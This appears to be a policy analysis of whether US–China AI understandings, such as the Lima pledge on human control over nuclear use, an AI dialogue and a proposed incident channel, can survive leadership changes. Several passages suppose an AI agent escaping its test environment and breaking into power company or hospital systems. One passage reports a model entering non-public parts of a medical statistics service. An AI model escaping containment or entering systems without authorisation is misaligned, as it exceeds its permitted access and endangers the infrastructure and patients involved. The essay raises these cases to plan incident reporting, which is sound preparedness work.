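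Xi proposed the "new model" on a visit to Washington in February 2012, before he became China's leader, and again as president in 2013. He defined it as no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect and win-win cooperation. Critics in Washington objected to "mutual respect", which could mean accepting whatever China called a core interest. The German Marshall Fund says the Obama administration never accepted the formula. The administration did not accept Xi's definition, but Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, said in November 2013 that the United States wanted to "operationalize" a new model. The administration later avoided the phrase.

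Rex Tillerson, Trump's first secretary of state, revived the definition in Beijing on 18 March 2017. According to *Rex Tillerson and Wang Yi, Remarks after meeting, March 18, 2017*, he said an understanding of "non-conflict, non-confrontation, mutual respect, and win-win cooperation" had guided the US–China relationship since it opened more than 40 years earlier. The Wilson Center's *What Just Happened in Beijing?* criticized this as more than Beijing had asked for, because it treated Xi's recent proposal as the settled basis of the whole relationship. Asia Times (2017) reported that the state newspaper Global Times ran several pieces welcoming the remarks as an explicit endorsement.

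Ankit Panda, writing in the South China Morning Post, advised against reading much into Tillerson's choice of words, and later events support that advice. In December 2017 the White House called China a revisionist power in its security strategy, and in 2018 Trump started the trade war. Having an American endorsement on record did not help Beijing when American policy changed.

### What Beijing says Biden promised

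Chinese officials assembled a set of assurances that they attributed to Biden. After a call between the presidents in March 2022, the Chinese foreign ministry reported that Biden had made five points: he did not want a new Cold War, did not aim to change China's system, did not direct American alliances against China, did not support independence for Taiwan, and did not intend to seek a conflict. In its own summary of the call, the White House listed none of these and said only that American policy on Taiwan had not changed and that the United States opposed unilateral changes to the status quo.

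Biden and his officials had given most of these assurances in public at one time or another. Chinese officials combined them into one list, left out the qualifications, and cited the list when the United States did something they disliked.

The "San Francisco vision" came from the Woodside summit, where Xi set out five areas of joint effort, including managing disagreements and promoting cooperation. Chinese officials spent much of 2024 urging the Biden administration to carry it out. Beijing counted the Geneva talks on AI among the things agreed in San Francisco.

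Xi also adapted the term "guardrails", which Biden's officials often used for measures to stop competition from turning into conflict. In Lima, Xi listed four red lines for Washington, on Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system and its right to develop. He called them the most important "guardrails and safety net" for the relationship, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024).

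Trump had won the election by then, and Xi said China's goal of stable relations was unchanged and that he was ready to work with the new administration. Jake Sullivan told reporters that Biden was "not a conduit" for messages from Xi to Trump, so Beijing would have to tell Trump itself if it wanted him to know what Biden had agreed to.

China seems to have decided against holding Trump to the San Francisco vision, at least under that name. Wang's long briefing in May 2026 mentions neither the vision nor Biden. The omission was probably tactful, because Trump was unlikely to endorse a vision named after his predecessor's summit. But it also left the AI talks without the label Beijing had used to promote them.

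### One citation of Lima

The only official text that cites an AI understanding is China's national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published that April. In it, the ministry recalls that "the heads of state of China and the United States" affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The report does not name Biden, so the commitment reads as one between two countries.

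The ministry also reports that the leaders affirmed the need to address AI risks and improve AI safety, and stressed prudent and responsible development of military AI. Those points were in the American readout in November 2024, but not in the English version of the Chinese one. Seventeen months later, Beijing had put nearly all of the American version on record as something Xi had agreed to. The reason is unclear, though the negotiators may have settled all of it in Lima and the Chinese readout may have given only part. Either way, American officials can now cite a Chinese government document when they raise these points with Beijing.

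The ministry cited the Lima understanding to show China as a responsible nuclear power, and didn't ask Trump to do anything about it. The passage on Lima follows two joint statements with Russia on strategic stability. The report also cites a 1998 declaration in which China and the United States said they would not aim their nuclear weapons at each other, and a 2009 joint statement that reaffirmed it. It also describes a nuclear security centre in China, open since 2016, through which the two countries have run more than 300 events.

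Beijing seems to give the 1998 declaration more weight than Lima. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, also mentions the declaration but leaves out Lima, even though it calls for human control of weapons.

Three other Chinese statements to NPT meetings also don't mention AI. In *Statement on Nuclear Disarmament by Sun Xiaobo* (Sun, 2025), the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department asked governments to reduce risks "on the basis of previous consensus", meaning the 2022 statement by five nuclear powers that a nuclear war cannot be won. He cited that statement again a year later at the review conference, where he also accused "one certain country" of arbitrarily withdrawing from arms control agreements (Sun, 2026, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*).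 The third, *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), deals with nuclear disarmament.

*Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 25 points that the ministry wanted the conference to adopt. They include the 2022 statement and a request that Washington consider Russia's offer on New START, but nothing about human control. This is the most revealing omission, because the paper was an obvious place to try to hold Trump to Lima if Beijing had wanted to. Beijing may have preferred not to invite 190 countries to discuss its own command systems, which would fit its abstention on a UN General Assembly resolution that quoted Lima.

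The Woodside promise got even less attention when the AI talks returned. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the foreign ministry's spokesperson presents the talks as agreed by Xi and Trump, without mentioning the earlier round. Beijing did not campaign publicly over Woodside or Lima, as it does over the communiqués. The ministry's spokespeople take questions almost every working day, so one of them may have cited Woodside or Lima to Washington in 2025, and Chinese diplomats may have done so in private.

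Chinese scholars have been much more willing to cite the old understandings. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) noted that the second round of talks had never taken place, "but the high-level consensus remains". After the summit, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) described the new talks as a resumption and the Geneva talks as a step towards carrying out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco.

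Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, wants to extend the Lima understanding to Britain, France and Russia and add detailed rules for assessing risks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He also describes the understanding as broader than it was. His *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* presents it as a "clear red line" and a principle that nuclear weapons are "always under human control", but the readouts cover only the decision to use them.

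The most likely reason for the official silence is that the United States asked for the Lima understanding. Beijing mostly quotes past agreements to restrain the United States, and Lima's sentence on nuclear weapons restrains China just as much. This explains the silence about the talks less well, because Beijing wanted them. Reminding Trump that they had been Biden's idea might have made him less likely to agree.

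### A trap or ordinary good faith?

American critics say these formulas let Beijing claim agreements the two countries never reached. The German Marshall Fund expects China to call any unwelcome American action, such as an arms sale to Taiwan, a breach of "constructive strategic stability", and to back the complaint with threats and retaliation. ChinaFile warns that the phrase could become a trap, because it is code for "do it China's way". Cooper, in *A False Sense of U.S.-China Security*, thinks the May summit may have made war over Taiwan less likely in the short term at the expense of later stability. Clarke (2026) is more measured and judges that Washington accepted the phrase, "if not its substance", but that Beijing will still count this as a win.

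Chinese officials present holding new presidents to past agreements as a matter of keeping one's word. In Lima, Xi told Biden that promises must be kept, and that if the United States always said one thing and did another, it would damage its own image and the trust between the two countries. A 2017 article in the Chinese newspaper Huanqiu, translated as *Opposing Mutual Respect between China and US Is Classic Zero-Sum Thinking*, answered Tillerson's critics in the same spirit. Many Chinese scholars also seem to believe that the 2026 agreement is real. Tracking People's Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump* found them convinced that the Trump administration had accepted the new framing and understood China's concerns.

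China's argument for continuity is reasonable, because governments make agreements with countries rather than with individual leaders. The United States also invokes commitments made to earlier presidents when that serves its interests. In 2018, for example, Trump's officials accused China of breaking a promise on hacking that Xi had made to Obama.

China's position is weaker on interpretation. In a 2025 statement to a UN committee, the Chinese government opposed "selective application, unilateral interpretation" and withdrawal from treaties. But Wang's account of strategic stability, published within hours of the summit, was itself a unilateral interpretation. Beijing has a good claim when both governments published the same words, as they did with the nuclear sentence in Lima, but a poor one when the promise appears only in a Chinese readout.

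### Has it changed what Washington does?

The communiqués have probably affected American conduct. Every president since 1979 has kept relations with Taiwan unofficial, and Trump questioned the policy but backed down in 2017. But presidents did not follow the communiqués where they conflicted with both an American statute and what presidents wanted to do, so arms sales to Taiwan continued. George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters in 1992, ten years after Reagan's government said it intended to reduce such sales.

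There is little sign that the general formulas have restrained anyone. Brookings (2026) observed in September that Trump had made conciliatory gestures to Xi while his administration went ahead with a range of competitive actions. Beijing also cited the leaders' common understandings when it objected to the November chip rules, with no visible effect.

The Trump administration was delaying arms sales to Taiwan when the German Marshall Fund wrote about the May summit, which is the best evidence that the formula constrains US policy. Beijing wants the formula to produce that kind of restraint. But Trump also wanted trade deals and a successful visit by Xi that autumn, and either could explain the delay without the formula. Even ChinaFile, which argues for dropping the formula, concedes that Trump "is not known to let past pledges constrain present actions".

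Beijing will have a better American text on AI to quote to the next president than it had for Trump. In September 2026 the White House and China published almost the same words about a dialogue and an incident channel, so if either lapses after January 2029, Chinese officials could quote the American document in response. They could have done something similar in 2025, because the White House's Woodside readout also promised talks, but there is no public sign that they did.

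## Can changes in China's leadership undo an understanding?

A new leader in Beijing could undo an AI understanding, but this has not been tested because Xi Jinping has represented China in every one, from Woodside to Shenzhen. Earlier Chinese leaders mostly kept what their predecessors had agreed with Washington. Understandings are more vulnerable to changes below the top leader. Xi has removed many senior officials since 2023, responsibility for AI is scattered across ministries, and China now conducts the talks through one vice premier who may leave office by early 2028.

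### No heir in sight

The Communist Party chooses its leaders at a congress every five years. The next will meet in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026). Xi, who has led the party since 2012, will be 74. Specialists quoted in Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) expect him to take a fourth term. If he serves all of it, he will still be in power in 2032, near the end of the next American president's term. So the next change of leader that could affect the AI understandings will probably be the American one, in January 2029.

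Nobody outside the top leadership knows who would succeed Xi, and perhaps nobody inside it does. Researchers at the Asia Society Policy Institute told Infobae that naming an heir would give power to a subordinate whose decisions Xi could not fully control. Xulio Ríos, a Spanish China specialist, suggests watching Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who is 64, but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has picked him. Ding helps coordinate the big state programmes in AI and chips, according to the Asia Society. He would know AI well, though mainly as an industry for China to build.

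Yang (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*, writes that some observers had also seen Chen Jining, the party chief of Shanghai, as a promising candidate. On 24 November 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Chen for serious violations of discipline and law. "We have no idea what got him in trouble", wrote Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*. Chen had no public role in the AI talks, but if promising candidates can fall this suddenly, American officials can't learn much about China's next leader by watching who is rising.

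### The removals since 2023

Qin Gang was removed as foreign minister in July 2023, after seven months, and his predecessor, Wang Yi, returned to the post. The Woodside summit went ahead four months later. In 2025 the authorities reportedly detained Liu Jianchao, who ran the party's own foreign affairs department and had seemed likely to succeed Wang. Neither Qin's removal nor Liu's reported detention had a visible effect on any agreement with the United States.

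China's removal of its defence minister, Li Shangfu, in October 2023 may even have helped, because it took away one obstacle just before Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts. Li had been under American sanctions since 2018, and in June 2023 Beijing gave those sanctions as a reason for refusing a meeting with the US defence secretary.

The armed forces have lost far more people. The Central Military Commission, which commands them, had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, Infobae reports. Bishop counts four members of the current Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, as having fallen from power, including two vice-chairmen of the commission. The party elected 205 full members to its Central Committee in 2022, but only 162 attended the committee's October 2026 meeting, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session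 of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Deaths and illness may explain some of the gap.

This matters for the Lima promise because the commission also commands China's nuclear forces. A leader who distrusts his generals has good reason to keep the launch decision in his own hands, which is all the promise requires. He might also want machines to carry out the order so that fewer officers could obstruct it, and the promise doesn't cover that step. There is no public evidence that Xi is thinking this way, but the purges give him motives that he may have lacked, or felt less strongly, in 2024.

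Routine military contacts have continued, with two sets of talks in November 2026. The Asia Society reports that local teams in China that look for commercial technology with military uses also seem to have kept working after the purge reached a former head of the commission's science and technology arm.

The incident channel could suffer more, because it depends on officials reporting bad news quickly. China's disciplinary bodies punished 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026, including 105 of provincial or ministerial rank or above, according to Infobae. An official who learns that a Chinese model has broken into foreign computers may well prefer to wait for instructions. Brookings researchers Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias warn that Xi can replace the men he has removed but cannot restore trust, and that he risks becoming more isolated.

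### From the foreign ministry to He Lifeng

Foreign ministry diplomats led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024, but Vice Premier He Lifeng led it in New York in September 2026. A commerce ministry spokesperson said afterwards that the two countries had held "their first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Two days later, both governments promised a "next" round for November, probably counting New York as the first.

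The foreign ministry still answers some questions about the dialogue, and Beijing could again change who leads its side. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and the party's fifth-ranking leader, but there is no sign that it has done so.

He Lifeng has much more political influence than the diplomats had. He sits on the Politburo, oversees finance and trade talks, and has allies in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body he used to run. The Asia Society says the foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the agencies that manage AI. But most of those agencies don't answer to He Lifeng either. Ding supervises technology policy, another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, supervises industry, and Cai has a senior role in the party commission above the internet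 regulator.

He Lifeng was born in 1955 and will be 72 at the 2027 party congress. Leaders aged 68 or over retire under an informal rule, but Xi waived it in 2022 for himself, Wang Yi and a favoured general. If He leaves the Politburo at the congress, he will probably stay on as vice premier until the new government takes office in March 2028.

The trade talks would very likely survive He Lifeng's departure. Wang Yang, Liu He and He Lifeng have each held the job under Xi, and Beijing kept negotiating with Washington through both handovers. The AI dialogue is less secure because it isn't clearly part of the job. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) calls He Lifeng the "lead person for China-U.S. economic and trade affairs", which does not mention AI. A successor would automatically take over the tariff talks, but somebody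 would have to decide whether the successor also took over the AI dialogue or it went back to the diplomats.

Scott Bessent, He Lifeng's American counterpart, is also unlikely to be in office after January 2029. The dialogue could lose both of the people who set it up within about a year of each other. The climate working group survived a similar change on both sides in 2024, but it had already been meeting formally.

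### Many ministries, no owner

The Asia Society describes this division of AI work in China:

| Body | Its part in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Clears generative AI services for release; regulates algorithms, data and online content |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| NDRC | Planning, investment and data centres |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and funding |
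| Public security and state security ministries | Cybercrime, network security and intelligence |
| Armed forces | Military uses and risks |
| Foreign ministry | International talks |
| Commerce ministry | Export controls and trade measures |
| State laboratories and institutes | Testing models, without power over companies |

China keeps changing how it divides responsibility for technology policy. In 2023 Beijing took some high-technology work away from the science ministry, created a party commission to direct science policy, and put a new data agency under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). The NDRC has gained influence since, although it has little technical expertise in the safety of advanced models.

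The Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap". No Chinese body both specialises in evaluating the risks of the most advanced models and has authority across all the fields those risks affect. The laboratories can test a model but can't stop a company from releasing it. The Cyberspace Administration can delay a release, but it focuses mainly on information control and has no authority over the army or the intelligence services.

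Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escaped its test environment and got into an American power company's systems. The Chinese company's engineers would probably notice first. The internet regulator and the police would both have grounds to take the case, and the security ministry might want to keep it secret. He Lifeng could warn Bessent, but he commands none of these agencies, so someone above them all, probably Xi or his office, would have to approve the warning.

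The Asia Society also says the American government has much the same gap. The gap matters less for some promises than for others. China can keep the Lima promise without a new agency, for example, because its leader already controls the decision. The Communist Party can also overrule its ministries more easily than an American president can overrule Congress. Xi could quickly put one official in charge of AI risk if he thought it important enough.

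However, the Asia Society calls the Chinese system "fragmented by design" and says Xi has balanced his senior colleagues' portfolios instead of putting one of them in charge of all AI policy. Only the leader can coordinate such a system, so it depends on the leader's attention. If a successor spent the first years in office securing power, the dialogue and the incident channel could remain in place with nobody able to make them work.

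### What Jiang, Hu and Xi kept

Jiang Zemin handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002, and Hu handed it to Xi in 2012. Earlier agreements with the US generally survived both handovers, at least formally. Hu reaffirmed the 1998 declaration in which Jiang and Bill Clinton promised not to target each other's countries with nuclear weapons, and Xi's foreign ministry still cites it. The two countries still meet yearly under Jiang's 1998 agreement on safety at sea, and all three leaders renewed the science agreement that Deng Xiaoping signed.

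The declaration on targeting is the nearest precedent for the Lima promise. It is a short promise about nuclear weapons that requires neither country to give anything up, and outsiders cannot check it because a crew can quickly retarget a missile. That the declaration has lasted so long is some reason to expect both governments to keep affirming the Lima promise, but very little evidence that they will act on it.

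Regular talks also continued through a change of Chinese leadership. Hu and Barack Obama started the Strategic and Economic Dialogue in 2009, with cabinet-level officials on both sides. Xi replaced the Chinese leads when he took over, and the next round was held on schedule in July 2013. Trump's first administration ended that format in 2017.

China has been less reliable about promises that required it to give up something valuable. When it joined the World Trade Organization under Jiang, it agreed to open its card payments market to foreign companies by the end of 2006. Hu's government interpreted the commitment so narrowly that the United States brought a case and largely won it in 2012. No American card network received a licence until 2020, under Xi. All three leaders protected the same Chinese company, so the changes of leader explain almost none of the delay.

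Xi has also departed from his own words. In September 2015, beside Obama, he said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Within three years China had reportedly put missiles on three of its outposts in the islands. The best example of a later leader downgrading a predecessor's text is from 2017, when China's foreign ministry said the 1984 treaty with Britain on Hong Kong was a historical document that no longer had any practical meaning. Jiang and Hu had not gone that far. But China had become much stronger by then, which may matter more than who was leading it.

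Both handovers were also unusually orderly. Hu had been the presumed heir for ten years and Xi for five, so each had time to learn what China had promised and to help shape it. Xi has no presumed heir. In a study of military alliances, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that non-democracies are more likely to break a commitment when a new leader relies on different supporters from the last one. Jiang, Hu and Xi all rose through the same party, but an unplanned succession after years of purges might bring in a leader with quite different supporters.

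### Is China the steadier partner?

People who say a change of leadership can undo an understanding usually point to American elections, and the AI talks support them. Washington let the talks lapse after a change of president, while Beijing's aims hardly changed between the Geneva meeting and 2026. But this contrast is partly due to timing, because the United States has changed presidents three times since Xi took power and China hasn't changed leaders.

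Chinese governments also stop talks in protest, and they have done so under all three leaders:

| Year | Leader | Complaint | What Beijing stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Jiang | American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | Military contacts; arms control and human rights talks | Military contacts resumed in early 2000 |
| 2010 | Hu | Arms sale to Taiwan | Military exchanges | Resumed by the end of the year |
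| 2014 | Xi | US hacking charges against five Chinese officers | A joint working group on cyber issues | Replaced by a new dialogue in late 2015 |
| 2022 | Xi | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Climate talks, among others | Resumed by July 2023 |
| 2024 | Xi | Arms sales to Taiwan | Nuclear arms control talks | A three-way dialogue with Russia, announced in November 2026 |

None of these breaks followed a change of leader in China. Most were shorter than the two years between Geneva and the Beijing summit, and Beijing usually resumed contact. But they are harder to prepare for than an American election, because nobody knows when a crisis over Taiwan will come. For a dialogue that meets once or twice a year, losing a presidential term does more damage than a suspension of several months. For an incident channel, even a one-week suspension could do more damage than either if it came during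 a crisis.

China therefore has steadier aims but is less reliable about attending talks. The 2014 case is the most worrying for AI, because Beijing closed a technical channel over a dispute about the subject it was set up to discuss. If Washington charged Chinese engineers with stealing American models, suspending the AI dialogue would be an obvious response.

He Lifeng's involvement may give the AI talks some protection by linking them to the trade talks. Beijing tends to suspend what Washington wants more than Beijing does, and Beijing itself wants the trade talks. None of its eight countermeasures in August 2022 affected them. On 6 November 2026, He Lifeng told Bessent of China's "serious concern" over new American restrictions, Xinhua reports, and in the same call agreed to keep using the trade channel. Xi then met Trump in Shenzhen on the day the new chip rule took effect. The AI talks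 would have been easier to suspend if the foreign ministry had run them.

The protection lasts only while the trade truce does. Beijing cancelled a round of trade talks in September 2018, when Trump imposed tariffs on another $200 billion of Chinese goods. The New York meetings that produced the AI dialogue also dealt with extending the current truce, according to Global Times. If that truce broke down, a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks even with Xi and He both still in office.

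## Which AI measures are most likely to outlast a change of leaders?

Each country's own laws are the most likely to last, because neither country needs the other's help to keep them. Among measures that need both governments, an incident channel has the best chance, but only if permanent officials run it and use it regularly. The channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 has no publicly known office or staff, so for now it is closer to a leaders' statement than to a working channel.

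The table compares seven kinds of measure on the same five questions. The answers are judgments and could change with the content of a particular agreement.

| Measure | Does each side want it whatever the other does? | Permanent office and budget? | Does dropping it take a visible act? | Does it belong to one president or party? | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement | Sometimes, as with human control of nuclear weapons | No | No, silence is enough | Usually to the president who made it | Almost nothing |
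| Regular dialogue | No, a meeting needs both | Not yet | Only if the dates are fixed | For now, to Trump and Bessent | Staff time and criticism at home |
| Incident channel | Each wants to receive warnings but may not want to send them | Not yet | Yes, once people staff and test it | Less than a dialogue does | A few staff and some embarrassment |
| Exchange between testing bodies | Partly | CAISI in the US, no clear Chinese equivalent | No, officials can stop replying | Not strongly | Some risk of revealing secrets |
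| Parallel laws | Yes | Usually an existing agency | Yes, repeal | Less so if both parties voted for it | Falls mainly on companies or the armed forces |
| Binding executive agreement | Depends on the terms | It can create them | Yes, formal notice | Partly | Depends on the terms |
| Treaty | Depends on the terms | It can create them | Yes, formal notice | Least, because of the Senate vote | Depends on the terms, but getting one is hard |

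The new AI arrangements are poorly placed to outlast a change of president. In a speech on 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that US–China relations are now defined by the relationship between Trump and Xi, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That relationship may help the two governments get things done while both men are in office, but an arrangement that depends on it will lose its main support when Trump's term ends in January 2029.

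### What each measure would need

A dialogue is more likely to outlast a change of leaders if it continues unless someone cancels it. In September the two governments set a month for only one round of talks. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled on the two militaries' yearly talks about safety at sea. It would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for reporting incidents and review them afterwards. Specially appointed representatives would lead it, as in the old Strategic and Economic Dialogue. This would give the talks access to the countries' leaders, but the American representative would probably leave with the president. For the dialogue to survive, permanent officials would have to run its subgroups.

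MacCarthy and Schonander want a more modest arrangement, in which specialists from the two governments regularly compare how they test AI models and reduce the risks. Neither side would adopt a safety measure in exchange for a concession. They suggest covering only cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, also leans towards sharing good practice in testing for threats that cross borders. Such an exchange should be more durable because it involves no bargain that either side could accuse the other of breaking, but a sceptical president would also lose nothing by ending it.

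The choice of subject matters too. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 people to rate twelve possible topics for the talks. Seven had taken part in official US–China dialogues and six in unofficial ones on AI safety. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of producing a useful dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The group with unofficial experience was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and comes largely from Kimmel's own contacts.

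Parallel laws don't require negotiation. For example, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that both countries publish their research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on controlling AI. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, since Chinese developers could use this research to make their own models safer. A country can keep that kind of policy whoever governs the other one.

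Some of these rules don't depend on the president. An Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028, a year before the next president takes office. Congress could override it, but a president could not revoke it alone. But parallel laws don't give either government information about what the other is doing or help the two talk during an accident. In China, the party leadership can also change a law much more easily than an American president can.

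A binding executive agreement would suit the incident channel well. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggests copying a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other about nuclear accidents. A new president who wanted to leave an AI version would have to give notice, so the channel could not lapse through neglect. Waiting for a treaty makes much less sense. Kimmel considers one unlikely in the near term, and the Asia Society expects layered technical and political channels, which it thinks will take at least one to two years to build.

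### Designs for the incident channel

The most detailed proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh recommend a voluntary line between civilian agencies for sharing technical facts about accidents, model theft, and misuse by criminals or terrorists. The two governments would not use it to argue about blame or exchange intelligence, and they would handle attacks by either government through other channels. Officials would send regular non-emergency messages to keep the line working.

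On the American side, one proposal is for the State Department to lead, with support from CAISI. The department already houses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which operates around the clock and has exchanged notifications with Moscow since 1988. An AI centre could copy its management structure, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead.

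This plan would put diplomats and technical staff in charge of a channel that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated. The Treasury has the president's attention, but the Asia Society warns that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a role. The State Department is the safer choice for the longer term because it already knows how to run this kind of channel, though it would still need Bessent's help to get it started.

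One lower-ranking Chinese official could provide some continuity. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Vice Finance Minister Liao Min was involved in setting up the AI talks in spring 2026. Liao had also worked on trade talks with the United States under He Lifeng's predecessor, Liu He. A negotiator at that level can stay on when the vice premier changes, and would know what the two sides meant by the wording they agreed on.

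The proposals differ on whether to involve the armed forces. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political crises are especially likely to interrupt military contacts. Godek and Elmgren would include military cybersecurity officials and adapt the existing defence telephone link for accidents involving military AI. The two countries probably need both civilian and military channels, since a drone that strays because of faulty software is a military matter. But civilian channels have only limited protection from political crises, since Beijing suspended climate talks along with military ones in 2022.

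Xiao, a Chinese scholar at Tsinghua University, would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, an arrangement that could develop into a fuller crisis system as the dialogue matures. This design is the easiest to set up before 2029 but also the easiest to lose, because a list of names goes out of date when people change jobs. The list should instead name posts that are always filled.

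All these designs need a definition of an incident. Karson and Koh would define one as a single event in which an AI system endangers life or property and governments have to respond urgently on a large scale. That would exclude a case OpenAI disclosed, according to EconoTimes, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian medical statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would want to know, and might suspect American spies. A second, lower category for unauthorised entry into foreign government computers would cover such cases and give officials a reason to use the line more often.

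### A Saturday night in January 2029

Suppose a new US president takes office at noon on Saturday 20 January 2029. At nine that evening in Washington, Sunday morning in Beijing, engineers at a Chinese company discover that an AI agent has escaped from a test and is breaking into hospital computers in several countries, including the United States. The Chinese government decides to warn Washington.

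It is not clear from the public record as of early December 2026 whom they would call. Bessent would have left at noon with the rest of the Treasury's political leadership. The Senate might not have confirmed his successor yet, since it confirmed Bessent a week after Trump's inauguration. He Lifeng will probably have retired the previous March. A Chinese official could try the embassy, the presidential hotline or the defence telephone link, but the person who answered might know nothing about AI.

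Officials would still have legal authority to take the call. The president's power to conduct diplomacy passes to the successor at noon on Inauguration Day, and a presidential directive stays in force until a president changes it. An official at a permanent centre could therefore accept the message under the old president's instructions and pass it to the agencies that protect hospitals.

It would be harder for the US to warn China about an escaped American model, because explaining what the model was doing might require officials to reveal an American company's confidential information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such information without legal authorisation, and export controls may cover some of the technical details. An official on the new president's first night would be wise to ask a lawyer, who might well advise waiting. The government should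 therefore decide in advance which facts officials may share.

To warn Beijing about an AI accident, the US government would first have to learn of it. Karson and Koh say that both countries' systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped. A 2025 California law generally gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. China's general rules on serious cybersecurity incidents give most network operators no more than four hours. These rules cover different events, but an American government that learned of an accident after two weeks could hardly give Beijing a prompt warning.

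The Chinese end could fail as well. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* says that highly centralised decision-making and a reluctance to send bad news upward hinder crisis management in Beijing. It also warns that American leaders may misread a slow reply. Washington could take a few hours of silence as a sign of guilt when Chinese officials were only waiting for permission to respond. Requiring each side to acknowledge a message within an hour, even if a full reply has to wait, would help with both problems.

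The two governments would need to finish several jobs before the call if it is to go well. The law sets the dates for the American budget and handover, and the other dates are a workable schedule.

| By | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Each government names an office, and they agree on what counts as an incident |
| End of 2027 | They put the procedure in writing, including a time limit for acknowledging messages |
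| Early 2028 | Officers begin regular test messages and hold a joint exercise |
| March 2028 | The Chinese office confirms its staff and authority under the new government |
| 1 October 2028 | The American budget year that includes January 2029 begins, with money for the office |
| 1 November 2028 | American agencies finish their briefing papers for a possible new administration and include the channel |
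| 20 January 2029 | Permanent staff are on duty with standing instructions, and send a test message that afternoon |

The briefing papers would have made a difference in 2025, because Jake Sullivan advised Trump's incoming team only in conversation, which is easy to forget. A new team would find it harder to overlook a working office with a duty officer and a test due the following week.

The two governments may also need a line during the handover itself. Ruhl cites the reported use of the defence telephone link in 2020, when American officials learned that China's armed forces feared a surprise attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that no surprise was coming. The two officers already knew each other, whereas new officials would have to rely much more on the procedure.

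### What the 2027 Congress could do

The Congress that sits from January 2027 will be the last with much time to prepare for this handover, because its term ends on 3 January 2029, 17 days before the inauguration. Trump can veto what it passes, so new rules would need his signature or two thirds of both houses. To avoid a long fight over a separate bill, Congress usually adds a provision to the annual defence authorisation act, as it did with the investment limits and section 1638 on nuclear weapons.

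Congress could begin by giving CAISI its own legal basis. A 2024 bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have done this for CAISI's predecessor, but Congress never passed it. Legislators could also create an office for AI incidents in the State Department and require developers to report serious accidents to it quickly. The law could specify which facts the office may share with a foreign government. Legislators could also widen section 1638 to cover the warnings and analysis a president receives before a nuclear decision. None of these measures would order the president to negotiate with China, so they should mostly avoid the constitutional objection to laws that dictate diplomacy.

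A yearly report would be an easier step. If the office had to tell Congress how many test messages it had exchanged, a president could no longer abandon the channel unnoticed. The report would not need to describe the incidents.

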